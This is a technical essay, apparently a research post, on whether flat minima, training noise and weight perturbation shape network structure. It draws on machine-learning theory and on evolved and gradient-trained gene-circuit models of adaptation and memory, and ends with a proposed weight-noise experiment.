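Without a bias, a unit responds to half of all possible inputs, because it switches on for either an input or its exact opposite. It can't respond to only one example, so examples have to share units. In the BatchNorm network, the largest units that SAM produced responded almost entirely to the first two numbers, so flatness led to an interpretable structure here. The proof for this network requires a special training set, but the experiment produced this result without one. In the network with biases, SAM found a flatter solution than ordinary training with a penalty on large weights did, but SAM's solution did much worse on new examples.

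The LayerNorm network is harder to explain. Here too, some of the flattest solutions memorise the training data, but SAM found one that generalised. Because these solutions are equally flat, something else about how SAM moves through the weights must have led it to that one, and Wen and colleagues don't know what it was.

The data matter as much as the architecture. A ReLU with a bias switches on everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can respond to one example alone only if that example lies at the outer edge of the data. If the inputs are points on a line, only the first and last points qualify. Every other point has to share its units with other points, and flatness then favours simple functions. Blanc and colleagues proved that label noise in such a network leads to curves that bend back and forth no more often than the data require. In their experiments without label noise,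 each random start gave a different and more irregular curve. By contrast, Wen and colleagues' inputs are corners of a 30-dimensional cube, where a single boundary can separate any corner from the rest.

This suggests that flatness should become less informative as the number of inputs grows. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) reports experiments consistent with this. Networks learned a simple linear function from noisy examples, and their error fell more slowly with additional examples when the function had more inputs. With only five inputs, extra data hardly helped in some tests, and large training steps gave worse results than small ones.

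The loss function can also make flatness nearly meaningless. With logistic loss, a common choice for classification, the curvature falls as a network becomes more confident. The loss's second derivative is 0.0066 at a score of 5 and 0.000045 at 10, so a network can flatten its minimum by raising its scores. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss* uses this to construct arbitrarily flat solutions for any choice of labels, even random ones. In its experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size didn't converge to these solutions, especially with many examples. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) shows that flat minima and SAM can generalise poorly outside neural networks too, even in smooth convex problems, where the loss has no separate valleys.

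Ding and colleagues' theorem and Wen and colleagues' counterexample are therefore compatible. In a linear model every hidden unit affects every measurement, so a unit can't be used for just one example, and the flattest solution has to fit all the examples economically. Biases and ReLUs let a network give each example its own unit. The feed-forward layers of a modern language model also use nonlinear units that can output almost nothing for most inputs, so I see little reason to expect flatness alone to force economical structure there.

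### Different starts, the same representation

The noise of training can also affect a network's internal structure without leading it to a flatter minimum. Networks with different designs and training data often develop similar representations, i.e. similar patterns of internal activity for the same inputs, although the task alone doesn't require this. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) examines how networks that compute the same function can differ in which inputs they represent as similar, and suggests that further criteria, such as robustness to noise, could distinguish between such networks.

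Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain a proof that SGD makes such a choice in a type of deep linear network. After training with SGD, every layer of one such network has the same representation as every layer of another, up to a rotation, even if the two networks have different widths, depths and training data. Most of the perfect solutions lack this property, so it must come from the training process. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which contains the original theorem, suggests that representations become universal when training erases information about the initial weights.

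The two-weight network shows how this can happen. With tiny steps, two copies with different starting weights end at different perfect pairs, but with label noise, both end up with weights of equal size, wherever they start. Flatness and a shared internal arrangement go together in this case, but they don't have to. In Ziyin and Chuang's model, what makes the representations agree also causes progressive sharpening, the rise in curvature that Cohen and colleagues observed. Their proof covers only linear networks, and they list at least six ways the agreement can break down.

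## Evolved and trained networks that do the same task

Experiments on mutation and experiments on training mostly use different tasks, so it is hard to tell whether a structure comes from the perturbations, the task or the search method. Adaptation is a good task for comparing evolution and training because the theorems establish what an exactly adapting circuit must contain, and researchers have both evolved circuits and trained networks to adapt.

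### Circuits that evolved to adapt

François and Siggia (2008), in *A case study of evolutionary computation of biochemical adaptation*, started with random gene networks and evolved them in a simulation. Singhania and Tyson (2023), in *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation*, who built on this work, give the fitness function as

score = largest change in output / (lasting change in output + ε)

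where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite. A circuit scores well if its output responds strongly to a step in the input and then returns close to its old level. The simulation ran 50 circuits at a time, and in each generation the best 25 produced 50 mutated offspring. A mutation could change a rate constant, add or remove a link, or make a different molecule the output.

The simulation converged on two designs. Singhania and Tyson classify one as a balancing design, which is the feedforward type, and the other as antithetical feedback, in which two molecules remove each other in pairs. The second design seems to match the integral-feedback class.

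Mutation changed the parameters in every generation, but tolerance of those changes doesn't seem to have produced the designs. François and Siggia report that any reasonable combination of the two parts of the score led to the same networks. They also found that there is always a path to perfect adaptation along which fitness steadily improves, and conclude that their choice of mutation rates did not bias the results. According to Rockefeller University's *Simulator allows scientists to predict evolution's next best move*, the same series of mutations recurred each time they restarted the simulation. If every step towards adaptation raises the score, selection for adaptation is enough to explain the result.

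The way such programs select circuits can also weaken the pressure to tolerate mutations. *φ-evo* (Henry, Hemery and François, 2018) describes a program that reproduces the adaptation result. The program keeps the best half of the population unchanged and adds a mutated copy of each circuit in that half. Suppose that 80% of one circuit's mutated copies still work, but only 20% of another's. If each circuit left two mutated copies and then disappeared, the first would average 1.6 working descendants and the second 0.4, a fourfold difference. Under the program's scheme, each circuit survives and leaves one mutated copy, so the averages are 1.8 and 1.2, a 1.5-fold difference.

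### Near-perfect adaptation without an exact integrator

Singhania and Tyson evolved circuits with three nodes under a similar score, with ε = 0.05. As in Ma and colleagues' search, A receives the input, C provides the output and B can play any role. Each node's level X follows

dX/dt = γ·(F(W) − X)

where W is the weighted sum of the signals that reach the node and F is a steep S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The term −γX is a leak. A link from B to itself might have offset B's leak, but Singhania and Tyson excluded such links, so B could not be an exact integrator.

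Many circuits adapted well anyway. The table gives average scores after mutation and selection had adjusted the strengths of the links but not which links existed. The output can't change by more than 1, so no score can exceed 20.

| Design | Links | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | A activates B and C; B inhibits C | 15.25 |
| Feedback from the output | A activates C; C activates B; B inhibits C | 3.13 |
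| Feedback to the input node | A activates B and C; B inhibits A | 9.80 |
| Feedforward plus feedback from the output | The links in the first two rows | 9.34 |
| Feedforward plus feedback to the input node | The links in the first and third rows | 17.15 |

When mutations could also change the links, the feedforward loop persisted, while circuits with only feedback tended to gain one. Singhania and Tyson therefore call the feedforward designs evolutionarily stable. This stability is different from mutational robustness, because the circuits were moving towards designs with higher scores, and even the highest-scoring design can lose most of its score after a typical mutation.

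The comparison also puts feedback from the output at a disadvantage. In this model, the slope of F never exceeds 2.5 and no link is stronger than 1. A lasting change in C can therefore change B by at most 2.5 times as much, and B can then lower C by at most 6.25 times the lasting change, which limits the peak to 7.25 times the lasting change. The peak also can't exceed 1, so this design can't score above about 5.3, whatever the strengths of its links. An exact integrator has no such limit, so we can't conclude from this result whether evolution would favor feedforward over integral feedback if both were available.

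The feedforward circuit can score well because F is nearly flat at its ends. Suppose A and B both switch from 0 to 1 when the input arrives, B more slowly, and the weighted sum reaching C is A − B − 0.8. C starts at 0.0003, rises to about 0.88 while only A is on, and returns to 0.0003 once B is on too. If the link from B to C becomes 10% weaker, C settles at 0.0009 instead. The change is less than a thousandth of C's range, even though nothing in the circuit corrects the error.

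The same kind of margin protected the on-or-off genes in simulated networks, and it works here only because C rests near the bottom of its range. If the sum were A − B, C would rest at 0.5, and the same 10% change would move its final level to 0.73. The score doesn't specify where C should rest, so a circuit can score well by keeping C at a level where errors have little effect. Near-perfect adaptation can therefore survive moderate parameter changes without integral control, if the task doesn't specify the resting level.

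### Networks trained to adapt

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Finding gene network topologies for given biological function with recurrent neural network*, used gradient descent instead of mutation. Their circuit had two genes with levels g₁ and g₂ and an input I. Each gene's level followed

dgᵢ/dt = fᵢ(g₁, g₂, I) − gᵢ

where a small neural network computed f₁ and f₂. The target was a curve for g₁ that jumps after a step in the input and then returns to its old level. The loss was the distance between this curve and the actual one, and g₂ could do anything that helped. Shen and colleagues describe no noise in the weights.

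Training quickly produced almost perfect adaptation. To find the circuit inside the network, the researchers checked whether each gene's production rose or fell with g₁, g₂ and the input. The circuit contained both an incoherent feedforward loop and a negative feedback loop, although either one alone can be enough for adaptation. They then repeatedly deleted the link whose removal changed the behaviour least and retrained the network. This left the minimal feedforward loop. When they blocked the link from the input to g₂ from the start, which rules out feedforward, the same procedure left the minimal feedback loop.

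Both designs can appear in networks trained without parameter perturbation, so finding one in a trained network is not evidence that the network learned to tolerate changes to its weights.

Varying the *input* during training did make a difference. When Shen and colleagues trained networks with input steps of only one size, some learned a solution in which the input slowly raised g₂. Low levels of g₂ activated g₁ and high levels inhibited it, so g₁ rose and then fell as g₂ increased. Training with steps of several sizes eliminated these solutions, presumably because they depend on the final level of g₂, which can change with the size of the step. A network that has to adapt to many inputs needs a more general mechanism even if its weights never change.

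It is less clear whether the trained feedback loop contained an exact integrator. For g₂ to integrate, its production f₂ would have to rise by one unit for each unit of g₂, to cancel the decay. A diagram of only which links activate and which inhibit can't show this. The training runs also lasted only 40 steps of 0.2 time units, so the loss didn't penalise later drift.

Gene circuits have a way to cancel this decay without matching two constants. *Adaptation with transcriptional regulation* found that if every gene product decays in proportion to its amount, the feedback design requires the control node to activate itself. In the simplest version,

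dB/dt = B·(p·C − q)

B then stops changing only when C = q/p, and the logarithm of B accumulates the error. Changing the constants p and q moves the set point, but the system still adapts. The cancellation is robust because B multiplies the whole expression. A network that only adds weighted signals would instead need a self-activating weight exactly equal to the decay rate.

Shen and colleagues' second task shows that gradient descent favours some working wirings over others. A two-gene circuit had to oscillate in response to one input and hold steady in response to another. An exhaustive search of 2,304 wirings with standard gene equations found 104 that worked. Shen and colleagues then trained 200 networks with different starting weights and some noise in the gene levels, and these networks used only 64 wirings. Of the 64, 21 were among the 104 from the search, and another 15 differed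 from one of the 104 by a single link. Most of the 21 shared the core that an earlier study had found to be the most robust two-gene oscillator. But this preference depended on details of the training, because a different group of wirings was favoured when Shen and colleagues fixed the starting level of one gene, g₂, and trained the network to oscillate before teaching it the full task.

Other methods also reach the adaptation designs without weight noise. *Reconstructing gene regulatory networks of biological function using differential equations* (2022) trained a neural network that still adapted when there was noise in its internal and external signals. *Untangling the hairball* (2017) used an algorithm that simplifies a network by pushing parameters to their limits while monitoring the network's fitness. The feedback network had 12 parameters and didn't adapt at the start, but the algorithm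 reduced it to a standard form of integral feedback. Some conditions for integration, such as fully saturated enzymes, are parameter limits, which may be why simplification leads to them.

### Holding a value in memory

An integrator is also a memory, because it has to hold its value when the error is zero. This is difficult for a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself. A single unit that multiplies its activity by a weight w at each step holds any value forever if w = 1. If w = 0.99, only 37% of the value remains after 100 steps, and if w = 1.01, the value grows to 2.7 times its original size in the same time.

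The difference 1 − w is a leak. In the adaptation theorems, a zero leak can be part of the structure, but here the leak depends on the trained weight w. Noise in w damages the component that exact adaptation requires.

A larger network can store a value in a continuous attractor, which is a continuous set of states such as a line or a ring. For example, a ring could store a direction, with each point standing for one angle. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) describes the two properties that make this work. The network returns to the set if a small disturbance pushes it off, and it doesn't move along the set by itself. The second property is as fragile as w = 1, because almost any small change in the weights makes the network drift along the ring.

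Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, show that the memory nevertheless degrades gradually. They use a theory of sets that persist when a system changes slightly. After a small enough change, a set of states close to the old ring remains and attracts the network, but the network drifts slowly along it. The drift's speed depends on the size of the change, which lets them bound the memory error.

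For example, suppose that after a small change in the weights the stored angle θ drifts according to

dθ/dt = −0.01·sin(4θ)

measured in radians per second. The drift is never faster than 0.01 radians per second, so after 10 seconds the angle is off by at most 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. But the ring now has only four stable angles, 90 degrees apart. After ten minutes, nearly every stored angle has moved to one of them, which can be up to 45 degrees away.

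Ságodi and colleagues also trained recurrent networks to remember continuous values, and report that systems of this approximate kind appear as solutions. They conclude that continuous attractors are functionally robust. That seems right for short delays, but this robustness is weaker than the adaptation theorems assume, because the ring survives only approximately and exact storage is lost. They start with a structure and show that its function approximately survives, but they don't show that every network with a tolerable memory error must contain a ring, as a necessity theorem would.

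A network could instead store the angle as one of a fixed number of stable states. With 32 evenly spaced states, the error is at most about 5.6 degrees, however long the delay. If each state attracts nearby activity strongly enough, all 32 remain stable under small weight changes, although their positions may shift slightly. Under weight noise, discrete states are therefore better than a continuous attractor for long delays but worse for short ones. The structure that training favours should depend on the length of the delay and how much error the loss allows.

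The architecture matters too. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) trained networks to remember a location and later make an eye movement towards it. The networks used divisive normalization, in which the combined activity of a group of units scales down each unit's response. Across different random starts and network sizes, they came very close to a continuous attractor, with a maximum drift between 0.0001 and 0.001 in the study's units. According to the study, this is because the normalization makes such solutions easier to learn.

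### Two networks that draw the same picture

Picbreeder was a website where visitors evolved pictures. A small network generated each picture by computing the brightness or colour of every pixel from its position. Visitors chose pictures they liked, and the site mutated the networks behind them to produce the next set. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares some of these networks with networks trained by gradient descent to generate the same pictures.

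The researchers compared the networks by changing one weight at a time and observing how the picture changed. In the Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth while the rest of the skull stayed recognisable. In the network trained on the finished skull, changing single weights tended to distort the picture in ways that didn't correspond to its parts. They propose that gradient descent tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. A fractured representation splits what should be one function into several redundant pieces, and an entangled one lets functions that should be independent interfere with each other.

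This test changes parameters but doesn't measure robustness. If changing one weight opens the skull's mouth, the network is sensitive to that weight. The Picbreeder network differs in that the change makes sense to a person. A network that used ten redundant weights for the mouth might tolerate damage better but look more fractured. Good organisation and tolerance of weight changes can therefore conflict, as they do when dropout favours redundant copies.

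The two kinds of network also differ in ways other than mutation. Picbreeder's visitors saw a set of mutants at each step and picked the interesting ones. A network whose mutants differ in meaningful ways gives people more to choose from, so human choice may have selected for this organisation directly. The visitors also reached the skull through a series of other pictures, without aiming for it at the start, while gradient descent trained a network to reproduce the finished picture. The early pictures may have established features such as symmetry that later ones kept.

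The networks are also tiny compared with a language model, and each draws only one picture. A large network that has to handle many inputs might gain more from reusing the same function, or it might have more room for fractured pieces. To separate the effect of mutation from the effect of human choice, researchers could evolve networks towards the same finished skull image by automatic mutation and selection, then vary their weights in the same way. If those networks were fractured too, mutation alone would not explain the organisation of the Picbreeder networks.

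### An experiment with and without weight noise

A direct test of whether parameter perturbation produces integrators would train the same network on the same adaptation task with and without weight noise, then compare the resulting circuits. The two-variable circuit from the proofs suggests what to expect. Its control signal u accumulates the error with gain k and leaks at rate m. The table gives the typical error in the steady output for a disturbance of 5, with the set point and the output's decay rate both 1 and noise affecting only the leak.

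| Leak m | Gain k | No noise | Noise of size 0.05 added to the leak | Leak off by about 10% of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

With added noise, even the circuit designed as an integrator has an error. Doubling its gain halves that error, while reducing the average leak far below the size of the noise hardly helps. Added noise should therefore favour higher gain, as long as the circuit stays stable, more than a more exact integrator. Proportional noise leaves a leak parameter of zero unchanged, so it doesn't disturb the integrator. But if the leak is zero only because a self-activating weight cancels a decay rate, a 10% error in that weight brings the leak back.

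The experiment could have the following parts:

1. **Task.** A network with three nodes, each of which decays, has to return its output to its level before the step. The steps should vary in size, to exclude the trick that Shen and colleagues found, and the resting level should lie in the middle of the output's range, so that a flat part of the response curve can't hide errors.
2. **Noise.** Separate groups of networks train with no weight noise, with added noise and with proportional noise, at about 1%, 3%, 10% and 30% of the typical weight. Each random draw lasts for a whole trial. In half of the trials, the weights that act directly on the output also change partway through.
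3. **Architecture.** One version of the network only adds weighted signals, and the other can also multiply them, which makes the self-activating integrator in gene circuits possible.
4. **Controls.** Some networks train with noise in the input only, and others with a penalty on large weights. Comparisons should be between networks with the same error when there is no noise.

The change partway through a trial matters because only the feedback design can correct it. If noise that stays constant during a trial favours both designs equally but changes within a trial favour feedback, the timing of the perturbation determines which design is selected.

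To measure integral action, the experimenter could hold the output slightly above its set point and watch the signal that controls the output. An integrator's signal keeps changing at a constant rate, while a leaky integrator's signal levels off. With a gain of 1 and a constant error of 0.1, an exact integrator's signal moves by 5 in 50 time units, while the signal of one with a leak of 0.1 levels off after moving by about 1. The time it takes to level off gives the leak, and its initial rate of change gives the gain, so the test can distinguish a better integrator from a stronger but equally leaky controller. For feedforward circuits, where the integral can be a combination of several nodes, the experimenter would need to find a combination whose rate of change is zero only when the error is zero.

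Each group would need many networks, because the effects may be small. *How is gene-regulatory evolution affected by cell-to-cell variability?* (2026) used groups of 30 to compare simulated gene networks before and after evolution. Coherent feedforward loops, in which both routes push the output the same way, made up 51.9% of the feedforward loops in evolved networks and 50.4% in unevolved ones. Groups of 30 were large enough to detect that difference, but an experiment with only a few runs could easily miss one of that size.
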